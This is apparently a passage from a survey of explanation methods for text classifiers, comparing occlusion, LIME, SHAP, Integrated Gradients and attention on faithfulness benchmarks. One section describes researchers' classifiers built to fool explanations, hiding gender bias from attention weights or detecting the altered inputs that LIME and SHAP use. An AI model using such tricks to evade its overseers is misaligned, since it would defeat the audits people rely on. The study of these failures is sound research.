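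One test case was a note about a man with sudden facial droop and slurred speech. A model gave a probability of 0.987 that he needed immediate care, and deleting any single word changed this by less than 0.01. Single deletions therefore gave "droop" a score of 0.007 and "glasses", from a remark about reading glasses, a score of 0.005. SHAP scored "slurred" highest, at 0.154, but ranked "ambulance" second. LIME did best here, since its top four words all described the stroke.

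Delaunay also planted rules so that the right answer was known. Each harmless medical note came with an instruction to classify the case as urgent if the note contained certain code words, such as "saffron". In some cases one code word was enough, and in others the note had to contain two. A good explanation should rank the code words first. The table shows the share of top-ranked words that were code words, for six models that followed the rules:

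| Rule | Single deletions | LIME | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| One code word | 0.95–1.00 | 0.95–1.00 | 0.95–1.00 |
| Either of two code words | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.97–0.99 |
| Any of three code words | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.97–0.99 |
| Both of two code words | 0.96–0.97 | 0.96–0.97 | 0.96–0.97 |

Deleting one word at a time fails when the code words are redundant, because the remaining ones keep the probability high. LIME fails for a related reason. If each copy of the text lacks about half its words, only one copy in eight lacks all three code words, and LIME gives such incomplete copies less weight. Kernel SHAP gives a lot of weight to nearly empty copies, where a single code word can raise the probability from almost 0 to almost 1, so its importance is obvious.

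The results for redundant words come from only 27 different cases, but the gap between Shapley values and the other two methods is large and statistically significant. LIME did not fail on ordinary texts, where deleting its top words lowered the probability slightly more than deleting SHAP's top words did.

Deleting one word at a time also has advantages. It takes little compute, and it finds the decisive word when there is only one. For the smallest Qwen-based model in the audit, it agreed slightly better than SHAP with the words that people had highlighted on e-SNLI (0.59 against 0.57). But deleting its top-ranked words damaged the prediction less than deleting SHAP's, a test that matters more for faithfulness.

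### The baseline of Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients works best with a neutral baseline, because one can then attribute the whole output to the words in the text. But a classifier may not treat an embedding of zeros as neutral, since it doesn't represent any text. A baseline far from neutral is one possible reason for the odd negative scores in the misogyny benchmark.

The baseline also decides whether a missing feature can have a score. For a linear model, Integrated Gradients gives

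$$\phi_j = w_j\,(x_j - b_j)$$

where $b_j$ is the baseline value of feature $j$. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2 and an average value of 0.5, but is absent from the text, so that $x_j = 0$. With a baseline of zero, its score is 0. With the average as the baseline, its score is −1, because its absence lowers the output compared with a typical text. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose the average because about 87% of the feature values in their data are zero. A zero baseline would have given all of those a score of 0. Neither choice is wrong, since one asks what the features present contribute and the other asks how the text differs from an average one.

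Integrated Gradients needs a baseline, and SHAP and LIME likewise need a convention for missing words, which Palikhe and colleagues list as a weakness of SHAP. The choice affected results in Delaunay's audit, where replacing words with a mask instead of deleting them lowered comprehensiveness. Integrated Gradients at least makes the choice explicit, and running the classifier once on the baseline shows whether its output there is neutral.

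### The random samples behind LIME

LIME estimates its scores from randomly altered copies of a text, so different copies can give different scores. If each word is missing from half of the copies and all copies have equal weight, the standard error of a score is roughly

$$\mathrm{SE} \approx \frac{2s}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where $N$ is the number of copies and $s$ is the typical error of LIME's linear model. If $s$ is 0.2, the standard error is 0.04 with 100 copies and 0.013 with 1,000. The order of words whose scores differ by less than this is largely random. To halve the error, LIME needs four times as many copies.

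LIME also has trouble with long texts, because a review of 835 words has 835 unknown scores, too many to determine from 100 altered copies. It then depends on extra assumptions, such as a limit on how many words get a score. This helps explain why LIME found many more of the decisive words in long reviews when Bastings and colleagues gave it more copies.

Cesarini and colleagues reran LIME with a different random seed and its explanations received a perfect stability score, but the model they explained was a linear support vector classifier that used word counts. LIME's own model is also linear, so it can fit such a classifier well whichever altered copies of the text it draws. Transformers are much less linear, so this result is weak evidence that LIME is stable on them.

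SHAP also relies on samples when a text has more than a few words. Delaunay's audit tested a version of SHAP that explains log-odds and found a correlation of 0.86 between the word rankings from 512 and 1,024 altered copies of a text. This is high, but not high enough to trust small differences in rank.

Palikhe and colleagues raise three further objections to LIME, based on the conditions that Lundberg and Lee used to derive Shapley values. First, they correctly object that LIME's scores may not add up to the model's output. In the two-word review, with the weights that gave each negative word 0.204, LIME's constant and scores add up to 1.04, which is too high to be a probability. Second, they are also right that a word's score may fall even though the model has come to rely on the word more. Their third objection, that LIME may give scores to missing features, matters little for text, because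 LIME normally scores only words that occur in the text.

Users may also find explanations of single predictions unconvincing. Cesarini and colleagues showed 42 people explanations from LIME, from the rule-based method Anchor, and from two simple models that imitated the classifier as a whole. People rated LIME lowest for satisfaction, at 2.55 out of 5, compared with 3.04 for one of the simple models, a logistic regression. Of 39 people, 2 trusted LIME's explanation most and 27 trusted the regression's most. The researchers suggest that LIME picks rarer words, which seem less natural. These ratings measure how plausible the explanations seemed, so they don't show that LIME described the classifier less accurately.

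### The cost of Shapley values

Exact Shapley values are out of reach for most texts, and even approximations can be slow. Cesarini and colleagues measured how slow on film reviews. They varied how many of the most common words the classifier could use, and report the average time per explanation:

| Words in the vocabulary | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
| 100 | 1.07 seconds | 0.21 seconds |
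| 1,000 | 1.08 seconds | 40.18 seconds |
| 10,000 | 1.14 seconds | Needed more than 64 GB of memory |

SHAP was faster than LIME with small vocabularies but about 37 times slower with 1,000 words. Its explanations were also less faithful with 1,000 words, where the correlation between the scores of removed words and the resulting change in output was 0.78 for SHAP and 0.91 for LIME.

These figures overstate how much computation SHAP needs for this classifier. For the raw output of a linear model, if the words are treated as independent, a word's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between its value and its average value. Xie and Al-Moubayed used this shortcut to compute exact values for 32,768 features at once. Cesarini and colleagues were comparing methods that work with any classifier, so they used a general version of SHAP that cannot use this shortcut.

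No such shortcut exists for a Transformer, but the user can choose how many altered copies to use. With 512 copies, Delaunay needed 13 to 54 seconds per SHAP explanation for the five fastest decision models on a single consumer graphics card. A slower model with 9 billion parameters took 290 seconds. This is fast enough to check individual decisions but too slow to explain millions of them. Using a fixed number of copies also introduces sampling error, which affects LIME as well.

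### Attention weights without a class

Attention weights do not depend on the class being explained, because the encoder computes them all before the final layer turns the summary vector $h$ into class scores $Wh$. In a two-class classifier, swapping the two rows of $W$ swaps the "positive" and "negative" predictions but leaves every attention weight unchanged. The weights therefore cannot show which class a token supported, although they may show which tokens the network drew on.

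Attention therefore scored very low when Mersha and colleagues measured how much explanations differ between classes.

Lyu and colleagues trace a long debate about whether attention affects the prediction at all. It began when Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights of trained classifiers and found that the predictions often hardly changed. In one negative film review, most of the attention had been on "waste" and "asking". Moving it to "myself" and "was" had almost no effect on the output.

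Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that these weights were artificial and that a classifier would be unlikely to learn them in training. Pruthi and colleagues then trained a classifier that predicted people's occupations from words such as "he" and "she" while giving those words very little attention. Checking its attention weights would not have revealed the gender bias.

Other attribution methods besides attention also allow such deception. Slack and colleagues built a biased classifier that checks whether an input looks altered. It uses sensitive features such as gender for normal inputs and harmless ones for altered inputs. LIME and SHAP rely on altered inputs, so their explanations make the classifier look unbiased. Other researchers have manipulated gradients while leaving the predictions almost unchanged. These examples all involve deliberate deception, so they don't show how often explanations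 of ordinary classifiers are wrong.

The strongest evidence for using attention as an explanation comes from translation, where changing the weights that connect the translation to the original sentence substantially affects the output. This suggests that these weights are more closely tied to what the model does. The evidence is of little use for judging attention in a BERT classifier, which has no such weights.

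Attention also takes little computation to obtain, and it can be part of a better explanation. For example, multiplying it by the gradient for a class makes the result specific to that class. Fantozzi and Naldi found that attention is the most widely used basis for explaining Transformers, alone or combined with gradients or activations. However, an earlier survey they describe examined eight papers on whether attention is explainable, and six of them denied that it is explainable in itself.

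### Combinations of words

A single score per word cannot say how words work together. Suppose a classifier's output is 1 if a text contains the right code words and 0 otherwise. To see how words $a$ and $b$ interact, one can compute

$$I_{ab} = v(\{a,b\}) - v(\{a\}) - v(\{b\}) + v(\varnothing)$$

where $v$ is the output when only the words in brackets are present. The result is negative if the words are redundant and positive if they need each other:

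| Rule | Score of each word from single deletion | Shapley value of each word | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either word is enough | 0 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Both words are necessary | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Shapley values are identical for the two quite different rules because they show which words are important but not the logic that connects them. Single deletions distinguish the rules, but for the first rule they make both words look irrelevant. Computing both kinds of score would reveal more than either alone.

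Delaunay tested whether information about interactions helps an observer predict a model's decisions. Four language models had to predict how a small decision model would answer in 55 cases with hidden planted rules. With ordinary SHAP scores, the largest of the four was right in 80% of cases. When it was also told which pairs of words were redundant and which mattered only together, it was right in 98%. The improvement came from ten cases in which only one of two necessary words was present. The model got all ten wrong with SHAP scores alone and right with the extra information.

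A second model also improved clearly, but the other two gained little or nothing. The additional information therefore helps only an observer that can interpret it, and the study did not include people.

The main reason to score words individually rather than in pairs is practical. A text of 20 words has 190 pairs, and one of 835 words has 348,195, too many to compute or read. Single scores are still useful as a first step in choosing which pairs to examine. Delaunay used ordinary Shapley values to find the five most important words in each text, then examined only the pairs among those, which took 32 runs per text.

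### Importance and direction inside a language model

The size of an attribution score is meant to show how important a feature is, and its sign is meant to show which class the feature supports. Xie and Al-Moubayed tested size and sign separately on GPT-2 and found some evidence that size reflects importance, but none that sign reflects the class supported.

The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks GPT-2's activations down into thousands of patterns, few of which are active at once. Xie and Al-Moubayed trained two simple classifiers to recognise the sentiment of film review sentences from these features and used SHAP to explain them. They then strengthened each of 116 features inside GPT-2 and observed whether it became more likely to continue the text with "wonderful" or with "awful". The table shows correlations between the average scores and these effects:

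| Scores | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear classifier | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Weights of the linear classifier | 0.096 | 0.410 |
| SHAP, small neural network | 0.279 | −0.157 |

Both SHAP results for importance are statistically significant but weak, and neither SHAP result for direction differs significantly from zero. By contrast, the linear classifier's weights indicate direction fairly well but hardly indicate importance.

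Averaging explains at least part of the failure. For the linear classifier, the average SHAP score of feature $j$ is

$$\Phi_j = w_j\,(\bar{x}_j - \mu_j)$$

where $\bar{x}_j$ is the feature's average over 2,000 test sentences and $\mu_j$ its average over 100 reference sentences. Both samples come from the same collection of reviews, so the two averages should be nearly equal. Whether their difference is positive or negative is then largely a matter of chance, and it can reverse the sign of the weight $w_j$. A feature that strongly supports "positive" can thus end up with a negative average score. This is a fault of averaging signed scores, not of Shapley values as such.

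Scores for individual sentences avoid this problem, and they indicated direction better. Among features active in a sentence, the average correlation was 0.14 for the linear classifier and 0.09 for the neural network, compared with −0.31 and −0.44 for the averaged scores. But even 0.14 is very low. One possible reason is that SHAP explained the added classifiers, whereas the test measured GPT-2's own behaviour. A feature can help a classifier recognise sentiment without having much effect on the next word GPT-2 predicts.

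Judging the methods by their agreement with each other would have been misleading. For the neural network, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input ranked the features similarly, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 between methods, but none had a correlation above 0.28 with the measured importance of the features.

In a final test, Xie and Al-Moubayed added a clause with a clear sentiment to neutral sentences, or deleted the only sentiment word from others. SHAP identified the features that changed after an addition reasonably well, with an AUC of 0.79. After a deletion, its AUC was 0.52, almost the same as guessing, even though GPT-2's output moved in the expected direction in 77% of the deletion pairs. Xie and Al-Moubayed suspect that a deletion changes many features slightly, so no single one stands out.

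## Why comparisons rank the same methods differently

Comparisons can rank the same methods differently partly because the methods give different explanations of the same prediction. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) measured how much six methods disagree. Much of the disagreement, which looks very large on some measures, arises because the methods compute different quantities. Tests of faithfulness also measure different quantities, which probably explains many of the conflicting rankings.

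### Six explanations of one prediction

Krishna and colleagues first interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Most said two explanations disagreed if they had different top features, put the same top features in a different order or gave them opposite signs. Almost all said that the raw scores of different methods are not comparable.

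The measures therefore use only ranks and signs. For the $k$ highest-scored words of explanations $A$ and $B$,

$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|\operatorname{top}_k(A) \cap \operatorname{top}_k(B)|}{k}$$

Rank agreement counts a shared word only if it has the same rank in both explanations. Sign agreement counts it only if it has the same sign, and signed rank agreement requires both. Two other measures compare how the explanations order a chosen set of features. One is the rank correlation, and the other is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

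In their text experiment, Krishna and colleagues used an LSTM that sorted news into four topics with 90.7% accuracy. They compared LIME, Kernel SHAP, the plain gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad on the top 11 words, a quarter of an average text. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, but feature agreement could be much higher, for example 0.61 between the gradient and gradient times input.

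Krishna and colleagues read the low rank agreement as disagreement about more than 90% of the top words. This is too pessimistic, because a single new word in first place can move the others down one place and reduce rank agreement to 0, even though the two explanations share 10 of their 11 top words. The exact-rank rule of Mersha and colleagues has the same problem. Two sets of random scores for a text of 44 words would have a feature agreement of 0.25 but a rank agreement of only about 0.02.

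Sampling error may also contribute. LIME's rank correlation with the other methods was 0.4 to 0.6, while Kernel SHAP's was 0.2 to 0.4. Kernel SHAP used 500 altered copies for texts of about 44 words, but 3,000 for loan applications with only 20 features. Krishna and colleagues found that using more copies barely changed the scores, but small changes can still reorder words with similar scores. On photographs, where the features were whole regions, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 with each other.

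Other disagreements would remain even with unlimited computing time. On data about criminal defendants, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. The gradient measures how sensitive the output is to each input, while gradient times input measures how much each input contributes to the output, so both can be correct when their rankings differ. For example, for the linear model $f = 2x_1 + x_2$ at the point $(1, 5)$, the gradients are 2 and 1, so $x_1$ ranks first, but gradient times input gives 2 and 5, so $x_2$ ranks first.

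In a second study, 25 researchers and practitioners compared pairs of explanations for a neural network trained on the defendant data. When the explanations disagreed, participants chose Kernel SHAP 66.7% of the time and gradient times input 7.0% of the time. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or publication date. Another third were that an explanation matched their intuition, which suggests that the explanation is plausible but not that it is faithful.

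Krishna and colleagues report that, of the 14 participants who had encountered disagreements between explanations in their own work, 12 (86%) either used arbitrary rules of thumb or did not know how to resolve them. The other two proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful.

One response is to train models whose explanations agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) lets developers control during training how much a model's explanations disagree. This would reduce confusion for users, but explanations that agree can still be wrong. In Xie and Al-Moubayed's tests on GPT-2, several methods ranked features similarly, but none predicted the features' measured importance well.

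### Texts with missing words

An ablation test judges which explanation is more faithful from the classifier's output for texts that may be unlike anything in its training data. In "The film was not good", deleting "not" leaves a normal sentence with the opposite meaning, but deleting "film" leaves "The was not good", which hardly anyone would write. If deleting "film" changes the output, it is unclear whether the classifier relied on that word or reacted to the broken sentence. A method could therefore do well by picking the words whose removal does the most damage to the grammar.

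According to work by Hooker and colleagues, cited by Sarpong and Commey, this kind of damage can account entirely for a method's apparent faithfulness. Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining the model on inputs without the top-scored features, so that such inputs are no longer unusual. But retraining produces a different model, which may learn to use clues that the original ignored. Another remedy is to have a generative model fill the gaps with plausible content, but then that model also needs checking.

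The usual ways of removing a word each create a different kind of unnatural input:

- Deletion shortens the text and moves all later words to new positions.
- A mask keeps the positions. BERT saw masks during pre-training, but they replaced only about 12% of the tokens, and fine-tuning normally uses none. An ablation test may mask half the text.
- A vector of zeros keeps the positions too, but it doesn't correspond to any word.

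The choice affects results, as Bastings and colleagues found for LIME and Delaunay found for comprehensiveness. Two studies can therefore run seemingly the same ablation test but compare the methods on different inputs.

### Faithful only to trained interventions

In August 2026, the developers of the language model Steerling-8B proposed a stricter definition of faithfulness. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, set two conditions. The first is agreement, which means that the scores must predict the effect of an intervention, such as masking a word, to within a tolerance $\xi$:

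$$\lvert \Delta_{\text{observed}} - \Delta_{\text{predicted}} \rvert \le \xi$$

The second condition is validity, which means that the model must have been trained to handle the altered inputs. Ordinary ablation tests that use zero vectors, random tokens or arbitrary masks fail this condition.

The definition is always relative to a set of interventions, and the review with "dull" and "awful" shows how much depends on that set. The table compares the drop in probability that the scores predict with the actual drop:

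| Scores | One word deleted: predicted | One word deleted: actual | Both deleted: predicted | Both deleted: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.93 |
| Shapley values | 0.465 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

With a tolerance of 0.1, occlusion is faithful to single deletions and Shapley values are faithful to deleting both words. A comparison that deletes one word at a time will therefore rank occlusion higher on such texts, and one that deletes many words together will rank Shapley values higher, even if neither comparison contains an error.

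Steerling-8B meets the validity condition for masks because it was trained to restore hidden tokens, with a random share of the tokens hidden, anywhere from none to all. A token's score is the drop in the output's logit when a mask replaces it. The mask clearly means that the token is unknown, which differs from deleting it. If a mask hides "Kong" in "Hong Kong", the model can guess the missing word, so "Kong" may get a score near zero even if the model normally uses it.

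The main disadvantage is that a developer has to train the model for the explanation. Madsen and colleagues mention earlier work that added masks during fine-tuning, which is more practical for a text classifier. However, this produces a new classifier, which is also the drawback of prototype networks.

Steerling-8B's average benchmark performance was within about 10% of that of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. The part of the network that represents human-readable concepts takes up 4% of the parameters, and Madsen and colleagues found that its effect on performance was small and did not grow with scale. These figures do not isolate the loss in performance from training with masks.

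The same definition can apply to prototypes. In Proto-Trex, the contributions add up to the score before softmax, so removing a prototype that contributes 2.55 lowers that score by exactly 2.55. The contributions match the effects of removal perfectly, but the removal test may not be valid because the network was not trained with prototypes missing. Madsen and colleagues also require the human-readable description of an internal variable to be accurate before they call a model inherently interpretable. The training text displayed for a prototype may not describe it accurately, even when the prototype's numerical contribution is exact.

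Even with better tests, two studies that use the same texts, methods and measures may reach different rankings and both be right, because most comparisons train their own classifiers. Madsen and colleagues cite research showing that two models with indistinguishable accuracy can have contradictory attributions for the same input.

### Twenty measures on images and 3D data

The largest benchmark here, *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024), shows how much the choice of measure matters. It tested 17 methods with 20 measures: 11 of faithfulness, 6 of stability and 3 of complexity. It used nine datasets of images, 3D volumes and point clouds, which describe a shape by points in space. For each kind of data, it used two convolutional networks (CNNs) and one Transformer, giving 7,560 combinations of method, measure, network and dataset.

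Klein and colleagues ranked the methods by each measure and tested whether a method's ranks varied less than random ranks would. For occlusion, gradient times input, DeepLIFT and a relative of Grad-CAM, the ranks varied less than random in only about 27% of cases on images. The test can easily miss agreement among so few measures, so the true share may be higher. Kernel SHAP's ranks were usually consistent across measures, but mainly because they were near the bottom.

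Similar measures can rank the same method differently. On images, occlusion ranked 3rd of 17 methods in faithfulness when the test removed square patches, and 16th when it removed pixels in small steps. Klein and colleagues point out that occlusion itself works by covering patches, so the patch test closely repeats the method's procedure. The comparison of ProtoSurE with attribution methods had a similar bias, since ProtoSurE scores sentences and the tests deleted sentences.

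Measures that avoid unnatural inputs also changed the rankings. One of them, ROAD, fills the removed pixels with noisy estimates based on their neighbours. Its rankings correlated negatively with those of ordinary deletion tests. This shows that unnatural inputs are a practical concern, at least for images, though it doesn't prove that the deletion tests are wrong.

Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *DeepFaith* that the conflict between faithfulness measures is less fundamental than it looks. They prove that a single set of scores would be optimal on ten measures at once, if the measures define the effect of removing words in the same way and suitable scores exist. To be suitable, the scores must rank every possible set of words correctly by the effect of removing it when the scores of the words in each set are added together.

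When words are redundant, such scores may not exist. Suppose the review also contains "overlong". Deleting "overlong" lowers the probability by 0.10, and deleting "dull" lowers it by only 0.03, so "overlong" must have the higher score. But deleting "overlong" and "awful" together lowers the probability by 0.20, while deleting "dull" and "awful" together lowers it by 0.90, so "dull" must have the higher score. No single score per word can satisfy both requirements.

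Guo and colleagues also trained a network to produce explanations, and it had the highest overall faithfulness on the ten measures. They trained it on explanations that had scored well on the same measures, which gives it an advantage over the other methods.

### CNNs and Transformers

Klein and colleagues found that most methods ranked similarly across architectures. The exceptions were Grad-CAM and its relatives, and relevance propagation, which needed a different rule for Transformers. For the methods that work on both CNNs and Transformers, the published faithfulness ranks on the two architectures correlate at about 0.72 for images, 0.88 for volumes and 0.60 for point clouds.

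In *Does Explainability Transfer?* (August 2026), Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They benchmarked 13 explanation methods on 1,000 photographs and eight models, one CNN and seven from the Transformer family. The average correlation between the models' method rankings was only 0.35. It was 0.17 between the CNN and a model with linear attention, a replacement for ordinary attention that needs less computation.

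These correlations concern localisation, not faithfulness. The test counts a hit if the highest-scored pixel lies inside a rectangle around the object. A random pixel is a hit 61% of the time, and eight of the eleven methods scored at least 0.92 on the CNN, so tiny differences determine much of the ranking there. The test also assumes that the model uses the object, although it may have used the background.

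The choice of Transformers explains part of the contrast with Klein and colleagues, who used one design for each kind of data. In Nishankar and colleagues' results, the rankings for the CNN and a standard vision Transformer have a correlation of about 0.48, which rises to 0.73 without Grad-CAM++. The largest changes in ranking thus involve Grad-CAM and its relatives, as in the earlier benchmark, or models with unusual kinds of attention. The models also range from about 9 to 88 million parameters, so architecture may not be the only cause.

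The 2026 benchmark provides little evidence about how architecture affects faithfulness. The methods did not differ significantly on one of its two faithfulness measures ($p = 0.57$), and the result for the other was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. Nishankar and colleagues cut the random trials for the first measure from 100 to 20 to save time, which may have made it noisier.

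Both benchmarks leave out text, which is a serious limitation because Klein and colleagues found that rankings depend heavily on the kind of data. LIME had the worst average faithfulness rank on images and the best on point clouds. The failures with linear attention are unlikely to apply to BERT, which uses ordinary attention, but image rankings are still a poor basis for choosing a method for it. The direct evidence from text is more limited and includes the three network types in the 2020 diagnostic study and the grammar task, where the best method differed between GPT-2 and Llama 3.

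### Shared software and a checklist

Shared software can remove differences in how researchers program the methods and measures. *ferret* (Attanasio, Pastor and colleagues, 2022) is a Python library that applies the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP to a Transformer classifier. It computes three measures of faithfulness and three of agreement with human rationales. All methods explain the same model and texts, so none can score higher because its task was easier.

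The demonstration favoured SHAP for faithfulness, but it used only one sentence and ten hateful posts. All three faithfulness measures remove words, so they still give the model unnatural inputs. ferret and the ERASER benchmark also calculate comprehensiveness differently, so their values are not comparable. ferret discards tokens with negative scores, then removes the top 10 to 100% of tokens in steps of 10%, while ERASER stopped at 50%.

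*EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to eight methods and adds measures of complexity. Instead of removing tokens entirely, it randomly erases a share of the numbers in each token's vector, depending on the token's score. This damages the text less, but a partly erased vector still doesn't correspond to any word. Two methods that rank all words identically can also get different results, because the size of the scores matters.

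On film reviews, a different method did best on each property: DeepLIFT was the most faithful, SHAP agreed best with people, and Integrated Gradients gave the simplest explanations. Dhaini and colleagues conclude that users should choose a method according to the property they need.

Sarpong and Commey take a different approach in their checklist from July 2026, which asks researchers to report ten things. Many of the puzzles in earlier text comparisons concern one of them:

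| What to report | Example of why it matters |
|---|---|
| Model and output explained | Occlusion and Shapley values are closer for logits than for probabilities |
| Units scored, and changes to signs or scale | The "mean gradient" can average signed or absolute values |
| Baseline | An unsuitable one may have spoiled Integrated Gradients in the misogyny benchmark |
| Meaning of a missing word | LIME did worse with masks than with unknown-word tokens |
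| Path or sampling design | LIME's weights can move a word's score from 0.03 to 0.465 |
| Guarantees that hold or fail | Completeness almost ensured a perfect result in one film review test |
| Number of samples, seeds and uncertainty | LIME found more decisive words with 1,000 copies than with 100 |
| Whether scores depend on what the model learned | An untrained LSTM's explanations could agree with people about as well as a trained one's |
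| A measure of faithfulness and one of stability | The study of five encoders had no ablation test |
| Known weaknesses in the setting | Single deletions reveal little about long, redundant reviews |

When two methods seem to disagree, Sarpong and Commey would first check that both explain the same output and score the same units. They would then compare the methods' baselines and treatment of missing features, and then measure the sampling error. They would count the disagreement as substantive only if everything matches.

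By that standard, much of what Krishna and colleagues measured is not real disagreement, because the plain gradient and Kernel SHAP compute different things. The standard is fair to the methods but doesn't help users much, since they typically want to know which words mattered and get two answers. The procedure also doesn't settle every case, because occlusion and Shapley values for "dull" can pass all the checks and still differ, although both are correct.

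The checklist also doesn't ensure that studies will rank methods alike. For faithfulness, it accepts any one of several measures, including deletion tests and infidelity, which compares predicted and actual changes under random alterations. In the image results of Klein and colleagues, DeepLIFT SHAP, which averages DeepLIFT over many reference inputs, ranked 3rd on deletion and 12th on infidelity, while raw attention ranked 10th on deletion and 1st on infidelity. Two studies that follow the checklist could therefore disagree about which of these methods is more faithful if one uses deletion and the other uses infidelity.
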